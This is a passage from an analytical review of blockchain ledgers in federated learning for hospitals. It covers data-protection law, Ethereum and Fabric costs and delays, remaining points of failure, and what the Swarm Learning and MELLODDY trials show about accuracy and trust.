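The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and needs a contract with that controller. Hospitals that jointly choose a model's purpose, data and training method will usually be joint controllers, and must agree who answers patients' requests. An outside company that only averages the hospitals' model updates as instructed would normally be a processor.

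Whether the operator of a ledger node is a controller depends on what the node does. The EDPB says that operators who only check whether entries meet technical criteria might not be controllers. Nodes that score updates and vote on which ones enter the model have much more influence. In designs such as Biscotti and PoCQ, the voters also take part in training, so hospitals in that role would probably be joint controllers even if they did not vote.

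Public blockchains are much harder to fit into this scheme because their node operators might not take instructions from anyone. The EDPB strongly encourages these operators to form a consortium or another legal entity that can act as controller. Nodes outside the European Economic Area also make the rules on international data transfers relevant. A hospital consortium can require new members to sign standard contractual clauses before running a node, but this is hardly possible when operators are anonymous.

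### Opt-outs in the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation took effect in March 2025, but its main rules on secondary use, such as research, apply from 26 March 2029, or from 2031 for some kinds of data, including genomic data. A research team will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. The permitted purposes include scientific research and training algorithms. The regulation forbids other uses, such as marketing or refusing someone insurance.

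The researchers then work in a secure processing environment and may take only non-personal data out of it. This could be an obstacle to federated learning, because the restriction also applies to model updates. A consortium would have to either show that its updates are anonymous or have them averaged inside an approved environment.

Patients do not have to consent to this use, but they can opt out without giving a reason. An opt-out does not affect permits that the access body has already issued. If the patient in the example opted out after round 20 and the permit had been issued before then, the remaining 30 rounds could lawfully include that patient's data. A consent contract would have excluded the data from round 21 onward. A contract that excluded everybody who had not actively agreed could also withhold data that the hospital has a duty to supply.

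A smart contract could copy the terms of a permit, but only the access body's decision has legal force. Every hospital has to rely on that body anyway, which weakens the argument for decentralised control of access.

### Audit logs under HIPAA and the AI Act

Several laws require logs, but mostly of events that a ledger of training updates does not cover.

| Law | What the logs must cover | How long to keep them | When the duty applies |
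|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Activity in systems that contain or use electronic patient information | Six years for required documentation, with no separate period for raw logs | Already applies |
| European Health Data Space | Access to the secure processing environment and activity in it | At least one year for access logs | From March 2029 for most data |
| EU AI Act | Events while a high-risk AI system is operating | At least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

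HIPAA requires a hospital to give each user a unique identity, limit access to authorised people and programs, and regularly review records of activity, such as which employee opened a patient's file. A ledger that receives one digest per training round contains none of this information. HIPAA also requires a way to reach patient information in an emergency, so a hospital should not make ordinary clinical access depend on a smart contract.

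HIPAA conflicts less with a permanent record than the GDPR does. HIPAA gives patients no general right to deletion, and a hospital can correct a record by attaching or linking an amendment. Patients can revoke their permission for research use in writing, except where the hospital has already relied on it. In the example, that exception would probably cover the first 20 rounds. An ethics board can also waive the need for permission. However, a digest calculated from a patient's record number does not meet HIPAA's standard for a code in de-identified data, which excludes codes derived from information about the patient.

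The AI Act's logging duty covers finished systems in use, so a ledger of training rounds would not satisfy it. The ledger could support the separate technical documentation, in which a manufacturer must describe the training method and the origin of the data. The Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

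The ledger may be more useful to a hospital that adopts a model trained by others. The EDPB says that if the model still contains personal data, authorities should consider whether the hospital properly checked that the developer trained it lawfully. A reliable record of who took part and under which permits would help with that check, but would not prove that each permit was valid.

### The defenders' replies

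Defenders of blockchains have three main answers to these legal problems. One is to store only digests or commitments on the ledger. This answers the objection that patient data would stay there permanently, as long as consent entries and patients' keys are also kept off the ledger. It has no effect on personal data in the model updates or the trained model.

They also propose storing everything else where hospitals can delete it. This can satisfy an erasure request if the hospitals find and delete every copy.

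Permissioned membership makes it much easier to identify controllers and sign contracts with them. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) maintained its preference for permissioned blockchains despite objections. It also rejected the views that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR and that decentralisation exempts a public blockchain from it, and it declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. A consortium therefore cannot rely on its use of cryptographic commitments alone to show compliance. It must document why it needs a blockchain and why a less intrusive method would not suffice, which is difficult if a transparency log would serve the same purpose.

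Other defenders object to the guidelines themselves. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani argued that the 2025 draft overlooked the permanence of blockchains when it suggested that erasure might require deleting an entire chain. The final version still mentions this possibility. The objection is strong for Bitcoin, which has thousands of independent copies, but much weaker for three hospitals, which could use a separate ledger for each model and delete it when the retention period ends. They could also delete a ledger to destroy evidence of a harmful model, so their agreement should require an outside party, such as a regulator, to approve the deletion.

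## Cost, delay and remaining points of failure

Hospitals that use a public blockchain pay a fee for every entry, and the total depends mostly on how much data they write. With a permissioned ledger, which the EDPB prefers, they pay instead for the computers and staff that keep it running.

### Storing a model on Ethereum

Ethereum measures the work in a transaction in units called gas. Each computing step and each piece of stored data uses a set amount of gas, and the sender pays for it at a price that changes with demand. Users quote this price in gwei. One gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency.

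A smart contract stores data in slots of 32 bytes, and filling an empty slot has long used about 20,000 gas. A model with 25 million parameters at four bytes each takes up 100 megabytes, or 3.125 million slots. At 20 gwei per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether, the prices that Tertulino and colleagues assume, storing it would cost $3.75 million:

- 3.125 million slots × 20,000 gas = 62.5 billion gas
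- 62.5 billion gas × 20 gwei = 1,250 ether
- 1,250 ether × $3,000 = $3.75 million

Recording a digest of one update from one hospital in TBFL, a design with a ledger of approved hospitals, uses 46,873 gas and costs $2.81. This cost does not depend on the size of the model.

Both prices vary widely. On 3 December 2026, the price ticker in Basis Desk's *Ethereum Devs Set Glamsterdam Hoodi Fork for Dec. 15* (2026) showed gas at 6.7 gwei and ether at $1,559. At those prices, the digest would cost 49 cents and the model about $650,000. Even at the 200 million gas per block that Ethereum's developers are aiming for, a single model update would fill 312 blocks, or about an hour of Ethereum's entire capacity.

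### Fees for a round of training

With ten hospitals, a round of TBFL costs about $28 at the assumed prices, and 100 rounds cost $2,812. Setting up the contract adds about $43, and authorising each hospital adds $2.78. At the December prices, a round would cost just under $5.

A rollup, a network that executes transactions separately and posts compressed data about them to Ethereum, is much cheaper. Tertulino and colleagues estimate $0.14 per round on the rollup Arbitrum, or $14 for 100 rounds, not counting the fee for posting data to Ethereum.

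Designs that do more on the ledger cost more. Balla and Lalis measured 829.7 million gas in AuditFL's largest run, which had 200 participants. At 20 gwei per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether, that run would cost about $50,000. Each AuditFL participant uses about 300,000 gas per round, more than six times as much as a TBFL participant. Hospitals that already know one another may not need AuditFL's tickets and deposits.

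Published dollar figures are hard to compare because they are based on different prices. Sharma and colleagues estimate $8.50 per round on Ethereum for zkFL-Health, whose contract uses about 240,000 gas to check a proof of aggregation. The same check would cost $14.40 at the prices used for TBFL.

An Ethereum upgrade called Glamsterdam, which has run on the public test network Sepolia since October 2026, increases the gas needed to create and access contract data. On Sepolia, recording a digest in TBFL used a third more gas than before, authorising a hospital 2.8 times as much, and setting up the contract about seven times as much. If the main network adopts the same charges, the $28 round will cost about $37. Charges on the rollup did not change.

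The new charges are due to reach another test network, Hoodi, on 15 December (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*). The main network has no date yet. Brooks (2026), in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at Risk*, warns that the change could affect up to 15,000 existing contracts. A hospital consortium with a contract on Ethereum would have to accept such a change.

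### Waiting for confirmation

Recording a digest in TBFL took about 50 milliseconds on a local node, while a hospital's training took about 5 seconds per round. The claim that the ledger adds about 1% to training time is based on these figures, which leave out the time a real network needs to produce a block. The median wait was 10.6 seconds on the Sepolia test network and 1.2 seconds on Arbitrum's test network.

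Waiting 10.6 seconds doubles or triples the length of a 5-second round, but it would hardly matter for a large imaging model that trains for an hour per round. Tertulino and colleagues suggest hiding the delay by recording digests during the next round of training. This is awkward in their design because the next round starts from the new shared model, which can include only updates whose digests are already on the ledger. The aggregator would have to average the updates before their digests were recorded, then redo the round if a digest failed to arrive.

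Delays on a live network can be longer. Bayan, Mukhambetiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset of round-level federated learning and layer-2 blockchain overhead*, trained models on ten Raspberry Pi computers, using two datasets of recordings from motion sensors and other wearable devices. They sent 1,240 transactions to Base, a live network built on top of Ethereum. Confirmation took an average of 48 seconds with one dataset and 44 with the other, and one transaction took 244 seconds. Fees were a small fraction of a dollar per round.

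Consensus can take longer than training. In *BCFL-DAI-PUB*, a system for predicting credit risk, consensus took about 22 seconds on average, compared with 13 seconds for training. The 1% figure for TBFL is therefore weak evidence about other designs.

### Speed and running costs of Hyperledger Fabric

Fabric, the permissioned platform described earlier, has no gas fees. Sharma and colleagues report 850 to 1,200 transactions per second on a Fabric network of three organisations, where entries became final in under half a second. Ten hospitals that each record one digest per round produce 1,000 entries in 100 rounds. Fabric could process these in about a second, so throughput is not a practical limit for a ledger of digests.

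Other tests of Fabric with federated learning, in industrial networks, support the same conclusion. *PenTiDef* (2026) describes an intrusion-detection system whose ledger received up to 10,000 transactions, at 5 to 20 per second, without a failure. In *Lightweight ECC-Based Self-Healing Federated Learning Framework for Secure IIoT Networks*, the ledger held digests, signatures and verdicts on updates, and its nodes took 58 milliseconds on average to agree on a block.

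A blockchain network can be slower when traffic is light. In tests for *Incentive Alignment for Electricity Data Assets in China* (2026), the average delay fell from 489 milliseconds at 10 transactions per second to 166 at 50, because Fabric waits for transactions to fill a block. Hospitals would send far fewer than 10 transactions per second. The same tests produced conflicts when many transactions updated the same few records. If all ten hospitals added their digests to one shared list at the end of a round, some entries could fail because of such conflicts. Giving each hospital its own record avoids the problem.

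Throughput and delay also depend on settings, distance and the number of nodes. Melo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance Modeling and Evaluation of Hyperledger Fabric* that block size and the rate of incoming transactions could cut throughput by 70% and increase delay sixteenfold. *WiraChain*, a platform for exchanging clinical data, had average delays of 134 to 237 milliseconds on a local machine and 580 to 900 milliseconds in the cloud. Adding nodes slows a voting protocol because the nodes must exchange messages with one another. In a simulation for *FFT-GA-BC*, a biomedical design, consensus took about 2 milliseconds with 3 nodes and 1.2 seconds with 192. Even the slowest of these results would be acceptable for a training round that lasts several minutes.

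A more serious weakness of the zkFL-Health benchmark is that its reported speed comes from a less fault-tolerant system than the one Sharma and colleagues recommend for hospitals. They ran Fabric with Raft, a protocol that tolerates crashed nodes but not dishonest ones, although they say their design favours a ledger that can withstand both.

Fabric's cost per round is negligible only if fees are the only cost counted. The members also have to pay for servers, backups, security updates and someone to respond when a node stops. If this costs each of ten hospitals $100 a month, the consortium spends $12,000 a year, whether or not it trains anything. The same money would pay for about 430 rounds of TBFL on Ethereum at $28 each, or about 85,000 on a rollup at $0.14 each. A permissioned ledger such as Fabric may still be the better choice for legal reasons.

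### Memory and traffic in Swarm Learning

In 2022, Han and colleagues measured the resources that Swarm Learning used. With chest X-rays divided among three sites, each training node needed about 8 gigabytes of memory and between five and ten processor cores. The licence server needed about 7 gigabytes of memory, and the ledger node needed 2. In a separate test, increasing the number of ledger nodes from one to four barely changed the total load.

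The elected leader has far more network traffic than the other sites because they send it their models and download the merged one. In the X-ray test, each site in turn used 60 to 120 megabytes every five seconds (roughly 100 to 190 megabits per second). A hospital has to reserve this capacity even if it rarely leads.

The traffic figures also make it possible to estimate how often each site led. Suppose there are K sites. In each interval, an ordinary site sends its model once, while the leader sends the merged model to K − 1 others. A site that leads in a share p of the intervals therefore sends

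1 + p(K − 2)

times as much as one that never leads. In the test with eight sites, the least busy site sent 8.76 gigabytes and the busiest sent 51.1, or 5.83 times as much. Solving 1 + 6p = 5.83 gives p ≈ 0.8, so one site led about 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 12% for the next busiest site and almost nothing for the rest. The eight shares add up to nearly 100%, which suggests that the estimate is sound. In one of the tests with four sites, a single site led about 93% of the time.

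In these tests, one site held most of the power that a fixed aggregator would have had, which is a poor result for a system meant to avoid a central server. Han and colleagues propose replacing the election with proof of work, which shared leadership more evenly in their simulation. Hospitals that know one another could simply take turns leading in a fixed order and skip any site that is offline.

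Total traffic grew from 17.5 gigabytes with two sites to 52.6 with four and 122.6 with eight. The leader's role is enough to explain this growth. With K sites, K − 1 models travel to the leader in each interval and K − 1 travel back, so the totals should be in the ratio 1 to 3 to 7, and they are. Han and colleagues attribute the growth partly to slower learning when the data are more divided, but the ratio can be explained without this. Sharing the leadership equally would leave the total unchanged and give each of the eight sites about 15.3 gigabytes.

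### Is the single point of failure gone?

Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning*, argue that removing the central server makes a system more reliable and harder to attack. They add that this may worsen other problems, and that a network where every site connects to all the others is no more scalable than one with a server.

With a central server, ten hospitals make 20 model transfers per round, ten up and ten down. If each hospital instead sends its model to the nine others, there are 90 transfers. For a 100-megabyte model, this raises traffic from 2 to 9 gigabytes per round. Many designs with a ledger avoid the extra traffic by keeping a central machine that combines the updates, along with other central services.

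| Design | Central component | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Learning | Licence server | A site cannot start the software |
| Swarm Learning | Identity server | A new site cannot prove who it is (a consortium can connect several such servers) |
| TBFL | Credential issuer | No hospital can join, and existing credentials eventually expire |
| TBFL | Aggregator | Training stops until another aggregator takes over |
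| AuditFL | Task coordinator | Nobody averages the updates or closes the round |
| zkFL-Health | Aggregator with secure hardware | Training stops until someone provides a similar machine |
| The Raspberry Pi system | Aggregation server and file-storage service | Training stops, or auditors cannot retrieve the files behind the digests |

Sharma and colleagues' proof is meant to stop the central aggregator from cheating, but it cannot keep the aggregator running. They still list "eliminating the single point of failure in the central aggregator" among their achievements. The aggregator may be harder to replace than an ordinary one, since they say standard hospital processors are too slow to generate the proofs. The system also depends on the hardware manufacturer and on a certificate authority that decides which hospitals are genuine.

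Vendor code is another central component. If unpublished code has a fault, hospitals have to wait for the vendor to fix it, no matter how many ledger nodes they run. Swarm Learning's election code was unpublished when Han and colleagues tested it.

Storage can fail less visibly. In the Raspberry Pi system, the storage service was missing 24 of the 1,680 files that Bayan and colleagues expected it to keep, even after automatic retries. An auditor who followed the ledger's entries to those files might not find them.

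The ledger can itself become a point of failure. TBFL's aggregator discards any update without a digest on the ledger, so it has nothing to average when the ledger is down. An aggregator that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If failures are independent, adding a ledger that depends on one equally reliable machine raises the total to about 174 hours. A ledger that runs on three such machines and needs any two of them adds less than 3 hours. Replicating the ledger does not reduce the 88 hours due to the aggregator.

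An attacker might also try to cut hospitals off from the ledger by flooding the servers that connect them to it. TBFL's software rejects a fake participant's entry before it reaches the blockchain, so the attacker pays no fee. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that fees therefore do not deter such an attack.

### Lost keys and faulty contracts

A hospital that loses its private key can no longer record digests. In TBFL, the issuer can then authorise a new address and revoke the old one. A stolen key is worse, because the thief can send updates in the hospital's name until the issuer finds out. Revocation blocks later entries, but an update whose digest is already on the ledger still counts in that round.

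The issuer's key matters most because TBFL's contract recognises only the issuer that set it up, and its published algorithm contains no function for replacing that key. If a health ministry were the issuer and lost its key, nobody could admit or remove a hospital. Anyone who stole the key could authorise fake hospitals and revoke real ones. In either case, the consortium would have to set up a new contract and authorise every hospital again.

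For ten hospitals, this would cost about $160 at the assumed prices, or about $970 with Glamsterdam's charges. Getting all members to switch to the new contract at the same time would probably be harder than paying for it. Splitting the issuer's key among several officials would reduce the risk, because no single loss or theft would be enough to disable or compromise the key.

Contracts can also contain mistakes. The version of TBFL's contract used in the training runs does not emit an event when it authorises a hospital, so an auditor has to infer this from the issuer's transactions. Tertulino and colleagues wrote another version that does. Changing a contract on a ledger is harder than updating ordinary software, because the members must either move to a new contract or have given someone the power to change the old one. An administrator with that power could also change who may take part,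 so the hospitals would have to trust the administrator as well.

### When few hospitals run the ledger

The number of nodes is a poor measure of decentralisation. *A hybrid blockchain migration framework for converting traditional databases* describes a Fabric prototype for medical records with six "organisations", all of them departments of one hospital, including emergency, radiology and pharmacy. To simplify testing, a single node orders the entries. The departments might usefully check one another's entries, but the hospital's management could presumably instruct all of them to change the record.

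Separate hospitals can still share a point of failure. If they all rent their nodes from the same cloud company, one outage could stop the whole ledger. If they all hire the same contractor to run the nodes, the contractor's staff could control every copy.

Fabric's ordering nodes often use Raft, which *ACHealthChain blockchain framework for access control and privacy preservation in healthcare* describes as tolerating crashes. If three hospitals each run one ordering node, the ledger keeps working when one node crashes. Two hospitals can therefore also carry on without the third, and they can expel it if the consortium decides membership by majority.

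Requiring all three hospitals to agree prevents this, but any one of them could then block the replacement of a faulty contract. If a university or a patients' organisation joined as a fourth node, a voting protocol could withstand one dishonest member, as long as the new member is independent of the hospitals and can afford to run its node.

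## Trials on patient data and the evidence on trust

A consortium might accept the drawbacks of a ledger if it led to a better model or persuaded more hospitals to take part. The main trials on patient data used Swarm Learning, which uses a ledger to choose the site that merges the models. The trials are good evidence that hospitals can learn from one another's patients, but their comparisons cannot show whether the ledger helped.

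### Separating the ledger from the extra data

Suppose a hospital's own model has an AUC of 0.73, and a model it trains with two partners through a ledger reaches 0.77. The improvement may come from the partners' patient data, from the way the sites merged their models, or from the ledger. To isolate the ledger's effect, researchers would have to train another model with the same hospitals, merging rule and schedule, but with an ordinary server in place of the ledger. If that model also reached 0.77, the ledger would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

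This is the likely result, because recording updates on a ledger does not change their average. In the tests described earlier, AuditFL and the ledger-only version of iGRAIL were as accurate as ordinary federated learning.

A ledger could still improve a model indirectly, by helping to keep out harmful updates or by reassuring hospitals that would otherwise stay away, which would give the model more patients to learn from. But a trial cannot show whether a ledger attracts hospitals if the researchers already have all the hospitals' data.

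### Blood samples and chest X-rays on two servers

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues, some of whom worked at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, published the first large test in 2021. They trained models to identify patients with leukaemia, tuberculosis or COVID-19 from the activity of thousands of genes in more than 16,400 blood samples from 127 clinical studies. A fourth task used 95,831 chest X-rays from a public collection.

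They split the samples among several training nodes and kept a separate node for testing. To imitate differences between hospitals, they sometimes gave one node most of the patients with the disease, or gave each node samples measured with a different technique. They repeated each test between 5 and 100 times.

In the leukaemia tests, the merged model outperformed every node's own model and matched or came close to a model trained on the pooled samples. For tuberculosis, splitting three nodes' data among six made the nodes' own models worse but did not harm the merged model. On the X-rays, the merged model outperformed every node's model at recognising three abnormalities and images with no finding.

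The COVID-19 experiments are the most informative, because some of the data came from medical centres the researchers had recruited across Europe. The centres' patients differed in age, sex and severity of illness. The researchers trained on 80% of the data from six centres and tested on the rest. A model trained at one centre could not reliably recognise COVID-19 in patients from the others, but the merged model could, which is a strong argument for training across hospitals.

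However, the centres did not run the system themselves. All the simulations ran on two Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers, although Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues write that the centres "teamed up and joined the Swarm network". Each "site" was a container, an isolated environment for running software, so no hospital had to install a node, open its network to competitors or decide whether it trusted the arrangement.

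The researchers compared Swarm Learning with models trained at single nodes and on pooled data, but their main results include no federated model trained without a ledger. They did not show that Swarm Learning produces better models than federated learning, though their description of it as "going beyond federated learning" may fit its architecture.

### Colorectal and stomach cancer on separate computers

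Two later studies came closer to a real network by putting each dataset on its own computer. Saldanha, Quirke and colleagues (2022), in *Swarm learning for decentralized artificial intelligence in cancer histopathology*, trained models to predict BRAF gene mutations and microsatellite instability (MSI) in colorectal tumours from ordinary microscope slides. MSI is a sign of faulty DNA repair and can affect treatment. A good model could reduce the number of expensive genetic tests.

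One computer had slides from 661 patients in Northern Ireland, another from 2,448 patients in Germany, and the third from 632 patients, mostly in the United States. The researchers tested the models on British patients whose data they had not used in training.

Saldanha, Muti and colleagues (2022) used the same approach for stomach cancer in *Direct prediction of genetic aberrations from pathology images in gastric cancer*. They trained models on data from 418 patients from Bern, 903 from Leeds and 602 from Munich, and tested them on data from American patients. The models predicted MSI and the presence of Epstein–Barr virus, both of which are linked to a better response to immunotherapy.

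| Prediction | AUC of single-site models, lowest to highest | AUC with pooled data | AUC with Swarm Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.707 to 0.736 | 0.757 | 0.774 |
| MSI, colorectal cancer | 0.740 to 0.788 | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| MSI, stomach cancer | 0.558 to 0.784 | 0.820 | 0.809 |
| Epstein–Barr virus, stomach cancer | 0.667 to 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.837 |

The colorectal figures for MSI come from one of the two British test groups, and the 0.740 needs correcting. The article's text gives 0.833 for the model trained only in Germany and 0.740 for Swarm Learning, but the next comparison gives 0.833 for Swarm Learning. The two values seem to have been swapped, since the researchers report that Swarm Learning beat the Northern Irish model, which scored 0.788.

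Even with this correction, Swarm Learning's advantage over the German model was not statistically significant (p = 0.057), because that model's results varied widely between training runs. The abstract's claim that Swarm Learning outperformed "most" local models is therefore more accurate than the results section's claim that it did so "consistently".

For BRAF, Swarm Learning also beat the model trained on pooled data (p = 0.037), but this is weak evidence of a real advantage. Saldanha and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points, so their p-values reflect variation between training runs but not between patient samples. They also didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Swarm Learning used a different training schedule too, with more passes through the smaller datasets and less weight for them in the merge. An ordinary server could use the same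 schedule.

The stomach cancer results show why hospitals might want to train models with partners. A large local dataset evidently does not guarantee a model that works elsewhere. Leeds had the most patients, but the model trained there did worst, with an AUC of 0.558 for MSI.

Merging models was less reliable with small datasets. When each site used only 100 patients to predict Epstein–Barr virus, Swarm Learning scored 0.661, compared with 0.697 for Bern alone, 0.704 for Munich alone and 0.766 for the pooled model. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each model had only three training runs, too few to reliably detect a real difference. For the same reason, the similar scores of the pooled and swarm models trained on the full datasets do not prove that the two methods are equally good.

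Both studies used slides from several institutions, whose staff were among the authors. According to the articles, a research team collected the datasets and put each on a separate computer. Neither article reports a trial in which hospitals ran their own nodes. In the colorectal study, Saldanha and colleagues expect installing the system in hospitals to take considerable practical effort, and leave this to future research consortia. Neither study included a federated model without a ledger.

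### Twelve public datasets in SwarmMAP

The same research group later applied Swarm Learning to single cells. In *SwarmMAP*, Saldanha, Goepp and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify cell types from gene activity, which experts often do by hand. They used 12 public datasets, four each for the heart, lung and breast, with nearly 2 million cells from 284 donors. For each organ, three computers "representing the institutions" each trained on one dataset, and the fourth served as the test.

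The F1 score combines the share of a cell type that a model finds with the share of the model's labels for that type that are right, and a perfect score is 1. For the main cell types, the pooled model scored 0.958 on the heart data and the swarm model scored 0.934. Both scored 0.982 on the lung data. On the breast data, the pooled model scored 0.970 and the swarm model only 0.809.

The abstract gives 0.88 for the swarm model on breast data, but the lower figure of 0.809 fits better with the average of 0.907 that the researchers report. Using 0.809 gives an average of (0.934 + 0.982 + 0.809) / 3 = 0.908, while using 0.88 would give about 0.93.

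Saldanha and colleagues conclude that the swarm and pooled models performed comparably because they found no statistically significant difference. But they had only four results per method for each organ and level of detail. With four scores on each side, the test they used can give a p-value below 0.05 only if every score for one method is higher than every score for the other:

smallest possible p = 2 / 70 ≈ 0.029

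If even one pair of scores is out of order, p rises to at least 4 / 70 ≈ 0.057, so the test could easily miss a loss as large as the one on the breast data.

The averages give more weight to common cell types, so they also hide problems with rare ones. When the models had to distinguish finer subtypes in the lung, the pooled model correctly identified 82% of respiratory basal cells and the swarm model fewer than 10%. A similar loss of accuracy would be serious for hospitals that had joined a network to study a rare disease.

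The researchers mention scFed, a federated system for the same task, but did not compare their own system with it. They argue instead that Swarm Learning is safer because no participant "unilaterally receives or controls all clients' parameters". But in their three-site network, an elected leader still collects and averages the other sites' updates.

### The ledger in MELLODDY

Examples of separate organisations running their own nodes have to come from outside hospitals. One is MELLODDY (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery), in which ten competing drug companies trained models on their records of how chemical compounds behave in laboratory tests. According to slides from University of Maryland CERSI, a centre for regulatory science, the project ran from 2019 to 2022 with a budget of €18.4 million, and one of its aims was to show that a "trustless" platform was feasible.

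The ledger mainly kept records. In Technology Networks' *Maximizing Drug Discovery Success With Machine Learning*, Mathieu Galtier of Owkin, which developed the software, explained that the software used Hyperledger Fabric to make operations traceable. In Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019), project leader Hugo Ceulemans compared the ledger to a bank statement that partners could request after a training run. The article also uses the name "blockchain light".

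Johnson & Johnson, the parent company of one of the MELLODDY partners, said the companies would share the ledger so that there was "no central authority". It also described a central dispatcher through which the partners shared a common model. MELLODDY therefore spread control of the records more widely than control of the training.

The ledger seems to have gone into use. VentureBeat described a private blockchain as part of the platform, and all ten companies completed a joint training run in 2020. In Owkin's announcement, *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020), the word "ledger" appears only in the project's name. Owkin put much more emphasis on the security audits by an outside firm and each company's IT team. Galtier called these audits "an absolute prerequisite" for using the platform on sensitive data.

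The companies gained a little from working together. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that they used more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds. The joint models closed about 4% of the gap to a perfect score on one measure and 2% on another. A 4% gain of this kind would raise a company's own score of 0.70 to 0.712. As in the hospital trials, the comparison was with models each partner trained alone, so it does not isolate the effect of the ledger.

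MELLODDY shows that competitors will join a system that includes a ledger. But the companies were also offered audits, funding, control over their own data and the prospect of better models. No comparison group was offered the same project without a ledger, so the companies' participation cannot be attributed to the ledger.

### Substra after the ledger

Owkin's software, Substra, outlasted the project. Owkin made it open source and placed it under the Linux Foundation, as pharmaphorum's *Owkin taps Linux Foundation to open-source its AI learning software* reported. Substra could coordinate training either in distributed mode, where the organisations shared a Hyperledger Fabric ledger, or in standalone mode, where it kept its records in an ordinary database.

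The developers have since dropped distributed mode. On 5 February 2024, they archived *hlf-k8s*, the Substra component that set up the Fabric network, noting that they no longer maintained it and that Substra 0.34.0 was the last version to use it. According to Substra's *Releases*, they removed mentions of distributed mode from the documentation in version 0.35.0, which was followed by two more versions.

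Neither page gives a reason. The ledger may have been too expensive to maintain, or most users may have been content to let one organisation keep the records. The change shows that the developers still found the software useful without the shared ledger it was built to give competitors. MELLODDY ended before the developers archived the component, so the change does not prove that the ledger failed there.

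### Ledgers in hospital networks

Hospitals can also take turns merging models without a blockchain. In the stomach cancer study, Saldanha and colleagues named two open-source packages that developers could adapt to do this, Nvidia's NVFlare and OpenMined's PySyft. ODELIA, a European consortium that trains models on breast MRI scans, later helped develop MediSwarm, a swarm learning package built on NVFlare. Because NVFlare can rotate the merging among sites without a ledger, this suggests that ODELIA has moved away from blockchains, although the package's existence does not establish which software each hospital runs today.

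Other researchers still use a ledger. SwarmMAP, published in February 2026, ran on the Hewlett Packard Enterprise software with its Ethereum-based blockchain, but it used public datasets, and computers represented the institutions.

Wang and colleagues reviewed blockchain-based federated learning in medicine and described its use in real medical settings as "still highly limited". None of the 23 representative studies they summarised describes a group of hospitals using a ledger in routine work. Hospitals may have set up networks that are unreported or that appeared after the review's search ended in February 2025, but the published record contains much more evidence of prototypes than of adoption.

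Wang and colleagues suggest that cost is one reason, since hospitals have no clear evidence that the benefits justify it. If the main benefit is supposed to be trust, researchers would have to measure trust to provide that evidence.

### Three meanings of trust

Trust can mean a stated attitude, such as how confident a data officer says they are in a system. It can also mean willingness to take part, which researchers can observe by counting the hospitals that join and remain. Finally, it can mean warranted reliance, in which people depend on a system for what it does well and remain cautious about the rest.

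Trusting attitudes, trusting behaviour and warranted reliance do not always go together. A data officer might express great confidence in a blockchain but refuse to join because the hospital's lawyers object. Another hospital might join only because a funder requires it. A third might join enthusiastically because its managers believe the ledger checks the training data. The third hospital would show trust in both attitude and behaviour, but its reliance would be unwarranted, because a ledger of digests cannot reveal swapped tumour labels.

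Technical tests can help show what kind of reliance is warranted, but researchers have to question people or observe their decisions to learn about their attitudes and what they are willing to do.

None of the Swarm Learning trials did this. The colorectal study came closest. An expert examined 1,400 small sections of slides that the models had selected as important, looking for known signs of the genetic features, such as immune cells in the tumour, without knowing which model had selected each section. With 300 training patients per site, the BRAF models trained by Swarm Learning selected sections with some of these signs significantly more often than local models did. This may give doctors a reason to trust the model's predictions, but it isn't evidence of the ledger's value, because a model trained on the same data through an ordinary server might select the same sections.

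A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe the same hospital consortium to two randomly chosen groups of data officers. One group would read that a neutral operator keeps a signed log, and the other that the hospitals share a blockchain. Everything else, including the security audits and the legal agreement, would be identical. The researchers would ask each officer whether they would recommend joining.

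The experiment would need a fairly large sample. Suppose 50% would join with the signed log and 60% with the blockchain. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group would be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

Finding nearly 800 hospital data officers would be difficult, but a similar study with patients would be feasible. Patients could say whether they would allow the consortium to use their records.

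Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because people may respond to the word "blockchain" without knowing what it does. The researchers could also ask participants whether the system would catch a hospital that trained on false data. If the blockchain group were more likely to say yes, the ledger would have increased confidence because people mistakenly thought it helped detect false data.

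The Swarm Learning trials and the accounts of MELLODDY include no such experiment, and Wang and colleagues describe none among the studies in their table. These sources also report no surveys or interviews that compare people's views of a system with and without a blockchain. Researchers who study public attitudes or hospital management may have done this work outside the technical literature, but the technical trials report no measurements of a blockchain's effect on trust.

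### How the 2026 review supports its claims about trust

Reviews such as the one by Wang and colleagues will introduce many readers to the claim that blockchains improve trust. In the abstract, the researchers credit the combination of blockchain and federated learning with "decentralized trust", and they later state that its transparency "fosters trust in collaborative learning". The review draws on 111 papers, so it may appear to have a lot of evidence for the claim.

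Wang and colleagues searched for papers that combined terms for blockchains, shared training and medicine. They did not search for trust, attitudes, acceptance, surveys or interviews, so the search was not designed to find evidence on trust. They found 2,547 documents and cut these to 1,327 by removing duplicates, then to 319 and finally to 111. In the last step, they excluded studies that lacked empirical verification, technical details or experimental data. That step could have excluded a survey of patients without a technical design, even if the search had found one.

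They also scored each paper's quality on 12 points. The points they name include the description of the data, the design of the evaluation, and the discussion of attacks and privacy, but not whether anyone had asked the intended users for their opinions.

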